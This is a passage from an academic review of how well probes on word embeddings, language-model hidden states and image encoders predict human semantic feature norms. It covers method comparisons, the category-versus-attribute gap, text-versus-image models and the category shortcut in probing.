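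| Binder | 20 | ρ | 0.74 | 0.71 |

PLS is still slightly ahead on all three. Abdelhalim and colleagues describe these two methods as the standard choice in this research. Since the two score almost the same, much of the literature has in effect been using one method.

Whether a given *k* is too high depends on the measure. These are the results for PLS with the tuned value and with 300 dimensions:

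| Norms | *k* | F1, training concepts | F1, test concepts | MSE, test concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| McRae | 300 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Buchanan | 80 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 2.60 |
| Buchanan | 300 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 2.68 |

On the McRae norms, raising the number of dimensions, *k*, from 25 to 300 more than doubles F1 for the training concepts and leaves it almost unchanged for the test concepts. The squared error on the test concepts rises by nearly 40%, a sign of overfitting that is not visible in F1. On the Buchanan norms, however, the larger *k* improves F1 on the test concepts from 0.18 to 0.21 while making the squared error slightly worse. The larger value is better there for someone who wants ten good properties for each new word, even though Herasimchyk and colleagues would call it overfitted. Tuning *k* on one measure and reporting another can therefore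 reduce accuracy for no benefit.

### Repeating the comparison on language models

*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (Sullivan, 2025) reused part of Rosenfeld and Erk's design to compare language models instead of methods. Sullivan's model, GFoLDS, takes graphs of sentences' logical structure as input instead of text. An active sentence and its passive counterpart have the same graph, so the model doesn't need to learn that they mean the same thing. Its training data came from about 508 million words of Wikipedia, while BERT had roughly 6.5 times as much text. For a fairer comparison, Sullivan also trained two new BERT models on the same Wikipedia sentences.

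Each model supplied vectors for the McRae concepts, and modified adsorption predicted the properties of 50 concepts at a time from those of the rest. The scores are for ρ within each concept:

| Source of the vectors | ρ |
|---|---|
| BERT base, original | 0.247 |
| BERT large, original | 0.241 |
| GFoLDS | 0.205 |
| BERT base, trained on the Wikipedia sentences | 0.167 |
| BERT large, trained on the Wikipedia sentences | 0.134 |

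Sullivan concludes that a model can learn useful representations from less data if it starts from logical forms. The ranking supports this, but the new BERT models were weak baselines. Because of hardware limits, Sullivan trained them on batches of 16 examples instead of BERT's original 256, and the large one failed to learn properly until he reduced the learning rate. Using one prediction method throughout removes the unfair advantage that ties give to label propagation over regression. But the vectors determine which words are neighbours, so the number of ties can still vary with the vectors, and MAP would have been a safer measure.

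Rosenfeld and Erk's count vectors reached 0.281 with their best version of modified adsorption, which used shifted zeros, and 0.244 with the same version without shifting. A difference of this size could easily come from the settings, so the 0.281 score doesn't establish that the original BERT is no better than these count vectors.

*A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* comes closest to repeating the comparison of methods on a language model. It tested PLS, a neural network and label propagation on BERT vectors with three sets of norms. For whole words, the BERT vectors did about as well as ordinary word embeddings. The ranking of the methods could change within a single test. When Chronis and colleagues predicted Buchanan properties for words with two unrelated senses, label propagation scored 0.58 when trained on clusters of similar uses and 0.25 when trained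 on one average vector per word, while PLS scored 0.42 either way. They write that there is "no consensus as to which models work best for which datasets".

Nobody appears to have run the full set of methods on the hidden states of a modern large language model. Oneata and colleagues used only linear probes on Gemma's vectors. They used logistic regression for the McRae properties, where they had too few positive examples to train anything more elaborate, and linear regression for the Binder ratings. Tikhomirova and Wulff also used only linear probes. It is therefore unknown whether label propagation would keep its small lead in MAP on such vectors. Testing on the McRae norms alone would not show why it did or didn't, because their zeros are unreliable and they provide very few training concepts. The completed McRae labels that Oneata and colleagues made for 1,854 concepts would be a better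 place to start, because a zero there means that GPT-4o judged the property absent, not that people failed to mention it.

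## Which kinds of property can be read from the representations?

Average scores hide large differences between properties. In the 2010s, several studies concluded that word embeddings represent a thing's category ("is a bird") far better than its attributes ("is red"). Some researchers took this as a sign that a program cannot learn about colours, textures and sounds from text alone. Later tests, with fuller labels and with models trained on images, only partly support this explanation.

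### Categories and attributes

Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, compared taxonomic properties, which name a category, with all others, which they called attributive. They took the McRae properties that at least 25 concepts have and trained a linear SVM for each one on four kinds of word embedding. These are some of the F1 scores on held-out concepts, for three of the embeddings:

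| Property | Word2vec | GloVe | Word2vec with grammatical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fruit | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| a bird | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| a mammal | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| is dangerous | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| is large | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| is loud | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| is white | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Average of 7 taxonomic properties | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Average of 13 attributive properties | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

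The lowest taxonomic score on any of the embeddings was 0.60, and the highest attributive score was 0.50. A shortage of examples cannot explain the lower attributive scores, because the attributive properties had more positive concepts on average (61) than the taxonomic ones (42).

Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that a category is easy to predict because it bundles many attributes. Animals tend to have legs and mouths and to make sounds. Each attribute may leave only a weak trace in text, but together they separate animals from everything else. White things, such as swans and some houses, have little in common except being white. To test this idea, they found the five properties that correlate most strongly with each property across the McRae concepts. The average correlation was 0.62 for taxonomic properties, such as being an animal, and 0.32 for attributive ones, such as being white.

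The choice of properties explains some of the gap. Rubinstein and colleagues left out attributes that coincide with a category, such as "has feathers", because predicting them is the same as predicting "is a bird". This was reasonable, but feathers are as visible as colours. So they compared properties that follow categories with properties that cut across them, and the result doesn't show that visible properties as such are hard to learn from text.

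Lucy and Gauthier (2017) tested perception more directly in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*. They compared properties that people perceive through the senses with taxonomic and functional ones, such as "is a tool" and "does chop". They formed their hypothesis on the McRae norms, then tested it on 775 properties from the CSLB norms, fitting a logistic regression for each. The perceptual properties had a lower median F1 with Word2vec (95% confidence interval for the difference: 7 to 21 points) and with GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text (8 to 24 points). There was no clear difference with GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news (−1 to 16 points). They seem to have calculated F1 on the same concepts they used to fit the probes, which makes the scores hard to compare with those of Rubinstein and colleagues.

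The scores varied widely within each type of property. "Has whiskers" and "is juicy" scored above 50%, while "is curved" and "is chewy" scored below. The taxonomic property "is a vessel" and the functional property "is for weddings" also scored below 50%. Many of the visual properties with high scores name a part, such as legs or an engine.

Encyclopedic properties had the lowest median with every set of vectors in Lucy and Gauthier's results. They left this category out of the main comparison because it mixed simple attributes like "is fresh" with facts like "is found on farms". Later accounts have simplified these results. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), for example, summarises them as showing that perceptual properties are poorly modelled compared with encyclopedic and taxonomic ones.

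### Better labels and harder questions

False negatives in the norms may have made attributes look harder to predict than they are. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, removed this problem by having three annotators judge every pairing of 514 objects with 50 properties. They then trained small networks to predict whether an object has a property. Pooled over all the test pairs, F1 was 0.63 for GloVe, 0.67 for ELMo and 0.74 for BERT. An expert who judged a sample of 50 pairs scored 0.67. When they instead calculated F1 for each property and averaged the results, the expert scored 0.80 and BERT scored 0.67.

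BERT had an advantage in this test because Forbes and colleagues retrained the whole model on the task, so its score doesn't show what the original vectors contained. The GloVe vectors stayed fixed, and their score of 0.63 is far above the 0.31 that Rubinstein and colleagues reported for attributes with GloVe. Better labels probably explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different properties and kinds of probe.

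The models did much worse when they had to infer an object's properties from what people do with it. For example, anything you plug in probably uses electricity, and anything you can look through is transparent. Given only the verb, BERT had an average F1 of 0.25 per property, about the same as a coin flip (0.26), while the expert scored 0.67. Yet BERT was very good at matching objects with verbs (pooled F1 of 0.88). Forbes and colleagues conclude that the models learn only associations that people write down. People write about plugging in a robot, but have no reason to add that it runs on electricity.

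The task may account for part of this failure. The verbs came from annotators describing objects in photographs, and some, such as "pick up", reveal little about an object. On the pooled measure, even the expert scored 0.40, barely above BERT's 0.37.

Results for size also depend on how the question is asked. Whether people call a thing "large" depends on what they compare it with and on whether they think to mention it. In *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*, Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber tested which of two objects, such as a house and a person, is bigger or heavier. Probes on pretrained vectors were more accurate than earlier methods, including for objects that were not in the training data, and ordered all the objects consistently. An F1 of about 0.4 for "is large" therefore understates how much about size can be read from the vectors.

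### Dimensions of experience

Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, used PLS to predict the ratings in the Binder norms from ten kinds of word vector. For each dimension, they calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings across 534 words. The correlations averaged 0.77 for BERT, 0.69 for GloVe and −0.01 for random vectors.

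Word embeddings predicted dimensions to do with thinking, causes, social life and taste best, and those to do with space and time worst. They predicted most of the senses less well than thinking and social life. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that people learn abstract concepts mainly through language, so text carries more of what defines them. Results also varied widely within each sense. Colour, shape and movement were among the best predicted visual dimensions, and loudness, music and speech were predicted well among the auditory ones. BERT and ELMo did well and badly on much the same dimensions as the older embeddings.

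The high correlation for colour is compatible with the poor scores for "is white" and "is yellow" because the two tests measure different things. Binder's participants rated whether a thing has "a characteristic or defining color". A lemon and a strawberry can both get a high rating, so a probe may predict both ratings correctly without distinguishing yellow from red. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) acknowledges that the ratings record how salient an attribute is, but not necessarily its value. It also found social and cognitive information easier to predict than perceptual information.

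### Text models and image models

If text models do badly on some properties because they are trained without images, models trained on images should do better on them. Oneata and colleagues compared six text encoders with eleven image encoders. They represented each concept by its name or by the average vector of a set of photographs, and fitted a linear probe for each McRae property and each Binder dimension. The McRae scores are chance-corrected F1 in percentage points, and the Binder scores are errors (RMSE), so lower is better.

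| Encoder | Trained on | McRae properties | Binder ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | images with captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2B | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa | text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| ViT-MAE | images | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| SigLIP, untrained | nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |

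The best text model and the best image model score almost the same on the McRae properties, and the text models are slightly ahead on Binder. The untrained network scores above zero, presumably because similar photographs produce similar vectors even with random weights. Captions help but are not essential, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels and still did better than GloVe. Swin-V2, which Oneata and colleagues describe as also trained without labels, came close to CLIP.

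The same properties tend to be easy or hard to predict for all the models. "Is a mammal" was the most accurately predicted McRae property, and "different sizes" was consistently the worst. Coming in different sizes describes how members of a kind vary, which an average vector may not preserve, whereas being a mammal is true of each member. Of the ten types of property, taxonomic properties, visual movement and taste were the easiest.

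The image models generally did better than the word embeddings on functional properties, such as "is eaten", and encyclopedic ones, such as "grows on trees". The best image models did at least as well as Gemma and DeBERTa. This is the more surprising result, because these properties ought to be easier to learn from text. A photograph of a pan on a shelf, for example, doesn't show anybody cooking. But objects with the same use often look alike and appear in similar settings, so a probe trained on some of them can predict the use of others. Broad categories may also explain part of the result, because every model scored higher on properties that coincide with one.

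Individual properties can still favour one kind of model. Oneata and colleagues give these scores for four of them:

| Property | Swin-V2 (images) | CLIP (images with captions) | Gemma (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | 78.5 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| made of wood | 46.1 | 47.8 | 49.7 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 44.8 | 51.0 |

Gemma and the image models do about equally well on legs and sweetness. Text has a clear advantage only for danger. Both image models wrongly predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths usually show a table too. All the models made the same error for the kangaroo, which resembles four-legged mammals in most other respects.

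On the Binder ratings, Oneata and colleagues found hearing the hardest area to predict and anger the easiest dimension, whereas Chersoni and colleagues found that loudness and music were predicted well. The different measures may explain this. Oneata and colleagues used RMSE, which is low for any dimension on which the ratings hardly vary, and few of their 155 concrete objects have anything to do with anger. RMSE is therefore good for comparing models on one dimension but poor for deciding which dimensions are easy to predict.

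The comparison between text and image models isn't quite even. A word embedding has a single vector for "bow", which can mean several objects, while the photographs show only the intended one. This favours the image models, but the search for the best layers and tokens favoured the text models. Gemma 2B is also very small by today's standards. Differences of a point or two in the table are therefore not meaningful, and it is safer to conclude that largely the same properties can be read from models trained on text and models trained on images.

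### Choosing between text and pictures

An earlier study found a sharper division. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Obvious*, ranked adjectives for each noun in two ways. The language model RoBERTa filled in the blank in sentences like "A strawberry is generally ___", and CLIP measured how well each adjective fitted ten photographs of the object. The researchers then combined the two rankings:

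combined rank = (1 − *c*) × rank from text + *c* × rank from images

where *c* is how concrete people judge the adjective to be, from 0 to 1. If "yellow" has a concreteness of 0.9 and comes 20th from text but 2nd from images, its combined rank is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. For an abstract adjective like "annoying", the text ranking counts for more.

This table gives the percentage of nouns for which the top-ranked adjective was correct:

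| Method | Adjectives in the McRae norms | Typical colours of 109 objects |
|---|---|---|
| How often the two words occur together | 23.4 | 44.0 |
| RoBERTa | 24.6 | 48.6 |
| CLIP | 28.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3 | 37.9 | 74.3 |
| RoBERTa and CLIP combined | 39.9 | 88.1 |

CLIP was better at each noun's most concrete adjective, such as "yellow" for a dandelion, and RoBERTa was better at the least concrete, such as "annoying". Yang and colleagues attribute this to reporting bias: people rarely write that strawberries are red, because everyone knows it, but they do write that strawberries are delicious. Combining the two models with weights based on each adjective's concreteness worked only slightly better than using a fixed weight for all adjectives, so most of the gain came from having two sources of information.

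The result for colours is strong evidence that pictures can supply what a text model fails to produce. But it concerns the words a model predicts to complete a sentence, and a model may predict "delicious" for "strawberry" even if its vectors distinguish red things from yellow ones. The much larger GPT-3 also closed most of the gap to CLIP on colours without being trained on images, and it was the only text model that did better on concrete adjectives than on abstract ones. However, its answers were not always specific to the noun. It proposed "tart", "acidic", "sweet", "juicy" and "smooth" for 20 nouns, mostly fruits but also "cap" and "cape".

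### From English to Chinese

Nearly all these results are for English. In *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models*, Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) collected Binder-style ratings for 535 Chinese words from at least 30 native speakers per word. The words were translated from the English list, except that the erhu, a Chinese stringed instrument, replaced the banjo. The paper compares the two languages on 59 dimensions.

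The average correlation between the English and Chinese ratings was 0.60. It was above 0.75 for shape, colour and pattern, but close to zero for "away" (movement away from the rater) and "surprised". Peng and colleagues link the low agreement on space and time to research on how differently languages describe them. Some of the disagreement may also come from translating the questions, since a question about "away" is harder to word precisely than one about "colour".

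They then predicted the ratings from averaged hidden states with a regularised linear regression, and separately asked GPT-4o to rate the words. The scores are rank correlations across words, averaged over the dimensions:

| Method | English ratings | Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on BERT for that language | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Regression on multilingual BERT | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Multilingual BERT, regression fitted on the other language | 0.35 | 0.36 |
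| GPT-4o, asked for ratings | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The lower scores for Chinese may not mean the models represent Chinese words less well. The Chinese raters often disagreed with one another, which makes their average ratings noisier and harder to predict. The English ratings have also been public since 2016, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training.

A regression fitted on one language carries over only weakly to the other, with a correlation of 0.35. But even a regression that reproduced the Chinese ratings perfectly would correlate at only about 0.6 with the English ones, so 0.35 is better than it looks. However, Peng and colleagues seem to have trained on all the words in one language and tested on their translations, so every concept tested would already have been in the training data. When the regression was trained on Chinese, the correlation ranged from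 −0.12 for "away" to 0.60 for moving like a living thing. The dimensions that carried over well were mostly those on which English and Chinese speakers agree.

When Peng and colleagues calculated the correlations within each word instead, even random vectors produced correlations of 0.32 in English and 0.42 in Chinese. Much of the within-word correlation of 0.69 for English BERT therefore comes from the average ratings of the dimensions.

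Peng and colleagues also summarise two studies in which researchers asked chatbots for ratings of sensation and movement. In 2023, Xu and colleagues found that ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's ratings well on abstract qualities but less well on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on some visual qualities, perhaps because it had also been trained on images. In 2024, Trott reported that GPT-4's ratings often agreed with the human average more closely than human raters agreed with one another, but that its agreement was noticeably lower for the senses. Large models therefore show the sensory gap found in word embeddings, at least when researchers ask for ratings directly.

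### Do perceptual properties need perception?

Some researchers argue that a model doesn't need senses of its own because patterns of word use already reflect what the people who write the text learned through perception. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes this view and also reports opposing evidence that embeddings capture the functions of things and encyclopedic facts about them but tend to miss their more obvious, concrete aspects.

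The gap between categories and attributes is weak evidence that perception is needed, because image models have a similar gap. Their training images show the colour of every object, yet "is a mammal" is still the easiest property to read from their representations. Rubinstein and colleagues attributed the gap to the many attributes that members of a category share, and this explanation applies equally to pictures. Lack of sight more plausibly explains why text models do poorly on typical colours, where CLIP did much better than RoBERTa. It may also explain some of the disagreement between chatbots and people on sensory ratings, though better text models have narrowed the gap on colours.

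High scores for text models do not show that perception is unnecessary. The probe learns which vectors go with "is yellow" from labels supplied by people or by a model trained on images. It can then group lemons with other yellow things, but this would not let a text-only model recognise yellow in a photograph. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* considers this missing link between words and the things they stand for a more serious limitation than gaps in the list of properties. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* holds that people may need perception to acquire concrete concepts, even if vectors learned from text contain enough information for many practical uses.

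## Do the probes detect the property or the category?

Most of the winged things in the norms are birds, so a probe can score well on "has wings" by detecting birds. This category shortcut works for any property that nearly coincides with a familiar category, and a high score doesn't show whether the probe has used it.

Sommerauer (2022), in *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, lists six concepts to sort by whether they can fly. A probe that recognised only birds would get half of them right:

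| Concept | Is it a bird? | Can it fly? | Would the shortcut work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| seagull | yes | yes | yes |
| table | no | no | yes |
| strawberry | no | no | yes |
| penguin | yes | no | no |
| aeroplane | no | yes | no |
| bee | no | yes | no |

In a real dataset, things like tables and strawberries far outnumber penguins and aeroplanes, so the shortcut does much better. Suppose there are 500 concepts, including 40 birds, of which 37 fly, and 8 other things that fly. A probe that detected only birds would find 37 of the 45 flying things and wrongly label the three flightless birds as flying, which gives an F1 of 0.87.

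### Comparing a classifier with plain similarity

Sommerauer and Fokkens designed their 2018 experiment to tell the property and the category apart. They used Word2vec vectors trained on Google News and, for each property, a list of positive and negative examples that they or crowd workers had checked. They then predicted the label of each word from all the other words on the list, in two ways:

- A classifier, either logistic regression or a small neural network, learned to separate the positive from the negative examples.
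- A similarity method averaged the vectors of the positive examples and counted a word as positive if it was among the words closest to this average by cosine. The researchers tried cutoffs from 100 to 1,000 words and kept the best one for each property.

The similarity method finds only things that resemble the average positive example as a whole. If both methods succeed, the property may coincide with a category, so the result is uninformative. If both fail, the vectors probably lack the property. If only the classifier succeeds, it has used something more specific than overall similarity. Sommerauer and Fokkens take this as evidence that the vectors capture the property itself.

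They predicted that being dangerous, killing and being used in cooking would be learnable, because these properties affect how things interact with the world. They expected that colours and "made of wood" would not be learnable. The table gives F1 scores, and the neural network's score is the better of two runs. The last column is the F1 for always answering "yes", which follows from the number of positive and negative examples.

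| Property | Similarity | Logistic regression | Neural network | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| is dangerous | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| kills | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| is made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| is black | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| is red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
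| is yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens tentatively conclude that the vectors represent danger well and colours poorly. The results for "is black" and "is made of wood" did not fit their predictions, and they attribute this to the choice of examples. Many of the black things were animals, and many of the things not made of wood were animals or food, so a classifier could do well by recognising those categories.

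This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the reasoning behind the experiment. The similarity method measures closeness to a single average, whereas a classifier can learn several separate categories, such as weapons, predators and drugs. The classifier can therefore beat the similarity method by a wide margin without detecting danger itself. Sommerauer later acknowledged that the comparison may be too coarse to rule this out.

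Another doubt is that much of the apparent contrast between danger and colours comes from how many positive examples each list contained. For danger, 177 of the 281 examples were positive, so always answering "yes" scores 0.77, well above the similarity method's 0.58. The similarity method probably did so badly because even 1,000 words are a tiny part of the vocabulary, and many dangerous things are not that close to the average. Compared with always answering "yes", the neural network gained 0.11 for danger, 0.12 for red and 0.23 for yellow, although these figures are not strictly comparable because gains are harder to make near the top of the scale.

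Some of the individual predictions are more persuasive. On a smaller list of only crowd-judged words, the classifiers labelled the rhinoceros as dangerous and the giraffe and the zebra as harmless, while the similarity method found mainly weapons and no animals. The neural network also correctly classified an imitation pistol as not dangerous. All the classifiers labelled cocaine, meth and oxycodone as dangerous, although these words are far from the average dangerous thing. But Sommerauer and Fokkens left out only one word at a time, so the classifiers they tested on cocaine had been trained on the other two drugs.

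They also tested words like "chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey", which can refer to an animal or to food. They trained the classifiers on words that are clearly one or the other, and hoped the classifiers would find both sets of properties in the ambiguous words. Instead, the classifiers recognised a word as an animal or as food only if that was its main sense. The F1 for "is food" was just 0.36. We would expect this if the classifiers sorted each word into its dominant category.

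### Hard cases within a category

The shortcut of detecting the category fails when positive and negative examples come from the same category, so Sommerauer and colleagues built their dataset around close pairs such as the seagull and the penguin. Sommerauer used the finished dataset to test 21 properties, with 60% of the words for training and 40% for testing. The tests used three sets of Word2vec vectors, one trained on Wikipedia and two on news.

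For each test word, Sommerauer looked up the most similar training word. If the two have the same label, a probe can succeed by copying the training word's label. A test word counts as a hard case when the labels are opposite, because copying then gives the wrong answer. "Duck" is a hard case for "flies" because its most similar training word was "rabbit", which doesn't fly.

These are the numbers of correct predictions with the Wikipedia vectors:

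| Property | Nearest training word has the same label | Nearest training word has the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| flies | 33 of 36 | 5 of 12 |
| is dangerous | 27 of 28 | 7 of 14 |
| has wheels | 30 of 32 | 3 of 6 |
| is red | 28 of 31 | 16 of 29 |
| is sweet | 37 of 47 | 4 of 14 |
| is used in cooking | 40 of 46 | 14 of 16 |
| All 21 properties | 641 of 716 (90%) | 132 of 267 (49%) |

With one of the sets of news vectors, the probes got only 40% of the hard cases right. A probe that always copied the nearest word would get none of them right, so the probes used some information beyond the nearest word. But they were far from detecting the properties reliably. Use in cooking is one of the few exceptions, but Sommerauer warns that the word list for it may contain accidental patterns, such as a difference in how common the positive and negative words are.

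Probes can get the hard cases right. Sommerauer ran the same test on grammatically or lexically marked gender, with "nun" and "actress" as positive examples and "actor" and "prince" among the negative ones, using lists matched in size to those for the properties. Over 20 such lists, the probes got 81% of the hard cases right with the Wikipedia vectors. Small training sets therefore can't explain most of the failures on the properties.

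The probes classified 5 of the 12 hard cases for "flies" correctly, but that score is probably too low, because errors in the dataset can explain some of the seven mistakes. Three were for "jet", "bomber" and "twinjet", whose nearest training word was "interceptor". The dataset counts an interceptor as something that doesn't fly, although the word usually means a fighter aircraft. Two more were for "machine" and "toy", which the dataset counts as flying. Only "duck" and "pheasant" are clear mistakes. The probes correctly classified "puffin" as flying, even though its nearest training word was "penguin".

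The results for danger depended on which text the vectors were built from. With the Wikipedia vectors, the probes correctly labelled the coyote dangerous, though its nearest training word was "rabbit". They also correctly labelled the turtle and the toad harmless, though their nearest training words were "alligator" and "snake". With the news vectors, the probes got all three wrong, and only one of ten hard cases right. Sommerauer suggests that an encyclopedia is more likely than a newspaper to mention that something is dangerous.

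Sommerauer also invented properties to measure how well a probe can do from similarity alone. The procedure starts with a random word, adds its nearest neighbour, then adds that word's nearest neighbour, and continues until the list is as long as the one for the real property. This might produce aeroplane, airport, albatross, penguin, seagull and ostrich. Nothing sets these six things apart from everything else, but a probe can still learn the list fairly well because similar words tend to have the same label. If the vectors contain specific information about a real property, it should be easier to predict than an invented one.

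Seven of the 21 properties scored higher than this control with all three sets of vectors: flying, being juicy, laying eggs, being square, being used in cooking, having wheels and having wings. Nine scored lower with all three, including black, blue, green and red. Danger scored higher than the control with the Wikipedia vectors but not with the Google News vectors, which had given Sommerauer and Fokkens their positive result. However, the control was especially hard to beat with the Google News vectors because Sommerauer had used them to find the neighbours.

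The probes did poorly on the hard cases even for some properties on which they beat the control, so Sommerauer suspects that they learn fine-grained categories rather than properties. Sommerauer's analysis of the training text, which compared the words near positive examples with those near negative examples of the same category, supports this. The text contained some direct evidence of most properties, such as the word "red" near the names of red things. But the vectors seemed to reflect two other kinds of evidence more strongly: the names of similar things, as when bird names occur together, and associated words, such as "pilot" near the names of aircraft. *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning* concludes in its abstract that word representations are more likely to reflect that a lemon is a citrus fruit than that it is yellow.

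All the probes in these experiments used fixed word embeddings. The hidden states of a large language model may contain more specific information, but a good average score on the norms would not show that they do. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the hard cases on those hidden states.

### Alike in most respects

Studies not designed to test for the shortcut also contain signs of it. Rosenfeld and Erk wanted to know why their methods predicted properties more accurately for some classes of words than for others. They treated all the words with a given property as a class and measured how much its members have in common. For each pair of words, they divided the number of properties that both have by the number that at least one has. If the norms list four properties each for the robin and the eagle, and the two share three, the result is 3/5. A class's consistency is the average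 over all its pairs. It is high for birds and low for things used by humans, such as the trombone and the submarine.

The table shows how strongly accuracy correlates with consistency and with distinctiveness, which is higher for smaller classes:

| Dataset | Consistency | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.753 | −0.149 |
| Vinson and Vigliocco | 0.429 | −0.054 |
| General Inquirer | 0.483 | −0.293 |
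| WordNet | 0.728 | −0.053 |

Except in the General Inquirer dataset, the consistency of a class matters a great deal and its size hardly matters. We would expect this if the methods mostly give each word the typical properties of its kind.

The correlation is indirect evidence, because accuracy is measured over the whole property list of each member of the class. The correlation of 0.753 shows that methods predict the properties of birds better than those of a mixed class, but not that they predict "is a bird" better than "used by humans". False negatives in the norms also affect the correlation, because they lower both a class's consistency and its measured accuracy.

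The predictions for individual words show the same tendency. For "lime", the top ten properties from Rosenfeld and Erk's best method for the McRae norms included yellow and red, which are typical colours of fruit, but not green. The other eight also describe fruit in general: a fruit, edible, sweet, grows on trees, small, round, juicy and has seeds. For "potato", the third property was "is green", which suits vegetables in general but not potatoes.

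The norms included no other flower for the method to copy from, and it predicted that a dandelion is both a vegetable and a fruit, is edible and tastes sweet. The average precision was 0.048 for the dandelion, compared with 0.407 for the lime. Rosenfeld and Erk conclude that the method seems to treat a thing without a clear category as a mixture of the nearest categories.

The vector for "lime" may still contain information about its colour despite these mistakes. The method was a form of label propagation, and Rosenfeld and Erk point out that a linear method could in principle find the "green" part of the vector. Sommerauer's results make this less likely for Word2vec vectors. The probes could weight each number in the vector separately, but "green" still scored below the similarity control with all three sets.

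### Grass-eaters and other animals

Oneata and colleagues looked for the shortcut across a set of properties. The dataset they used sorts concepts into broad supercategories, such as animals and food. For each property, they took the concepts that have it and calculated the largest share belonging to a single supercategory. Everything that tastes sweet is a food, for example, so the share for "tastes sweet" is 100%. They then correlated these shares with the probes' scores.

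The correlation was 0.54 for Gemma, 0.56 for GloVe and 0.59 for CLIP's image encoder. Properties confined to one supercategory were therefore easier to predict, whether the model had learned from text or images. The correlation was 0.34 even for the untrained image network.

A correlation of 0.54 to 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation in scores, so other factors account for much of what makes a property easy or hard. The share also measures recall, although Oneata and colleagues describe it as the extent to which predicting the supercategory would give high precision. All the things that eat grass are animals, so a probe that answered "yes" for every animal would find all of them, but it would also be wrong about every tiger and owl. To score well on "eats grass", a probe has to separate grass-eaters from other animals, and the supercategory doesn't help it do that.

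The result therefore does not show that the probes detect only "animal" or "food". They may detect that a concept is an animal and also detect finer differences, either between kinds of animal or specific to eating grass. Researchers could find out which by scoring the probes within one supercategory at a time, and then on pairs of similar animals with different diets.

### When is the shortcut knowledge?

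People use categories this way too. Someone who has never heard of a wheatear but learns that it is a bird will assume it has wings, and few of us would call that only a guess. Johns and Jones's formula rests on much the same assumption about how people learn new words. If that is right, a probe that predicts wings from "bird" works much as people do, and the shortcut may be part of knowing what an owl is.

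The way people write also supports this view. Sommerauer notes that texts are unlikely to mention that canaries lay eggs, although they make it clear that canaries are birds. A learner with only text would have to infer that canaries lay eggs from the fact that they are birds. When every member of a category has a property, there is little more to learn about the individual case.

But inferring that the wheatear has wings requires knowing that it is a bird and that birds have wings. The vector may supply the first fact, but the probe learns the second from the labels in the norms. If the norms labelled birds as having wheels, the probe would predict that the wheatear has wheels. Its success therefore shows that the vectors group birds together, which is an achievement for a model trained on text, but it doesn't show that the language model connects birds with wings.

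People can also make exceptions. Someone who knows about penguins will infer that a wheatear can fly because it is a bird, but won't infer the same about a penguin. The low scores on Sommerauer's hard cases suggest that probes on word embeddings often can't make such exceptions. The category is little help for properties like "is red", since many fruits are red and many are not.

Properties and categories also become harder to tell apart as the categories get finer. A probe that separates penguins, ostriches and emus from other birds could be detecting that they don't fly, or it could have learned a category of flightless birds. Both explanations predict the same answers for test words from the same groups.

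A probe that detects the property and one that detects only the category should give different results on new groups. Sommerauer and Fokkens proposed testing probes on categories that were not in the training set. For danger, a probe could be trained on animals and weapons, then tested on drugs and diseases, with harmless medicines and mild ailments as the negative examples. If it separated cocaine from a vitamin pill without having seen any drugs in training, a learned category of dangerous drugs could not explain the result.

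## Can a high score arise without knowledge of the properties?

A probe that detects only birds at least uses something true about owls. Researchers have also tested probes on nonsense labels, for example by assigning each concept random properties. Such a test, called a control, shows what score is possible without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Herasimchyk and colleagues ran several controls on property inference and concluded that accurate predictions are poor evidence of what a vector contains. Some of their results have simpler explanations than the ones they give, and these are more compatible with the vectors containing real information.

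### Learning random labels

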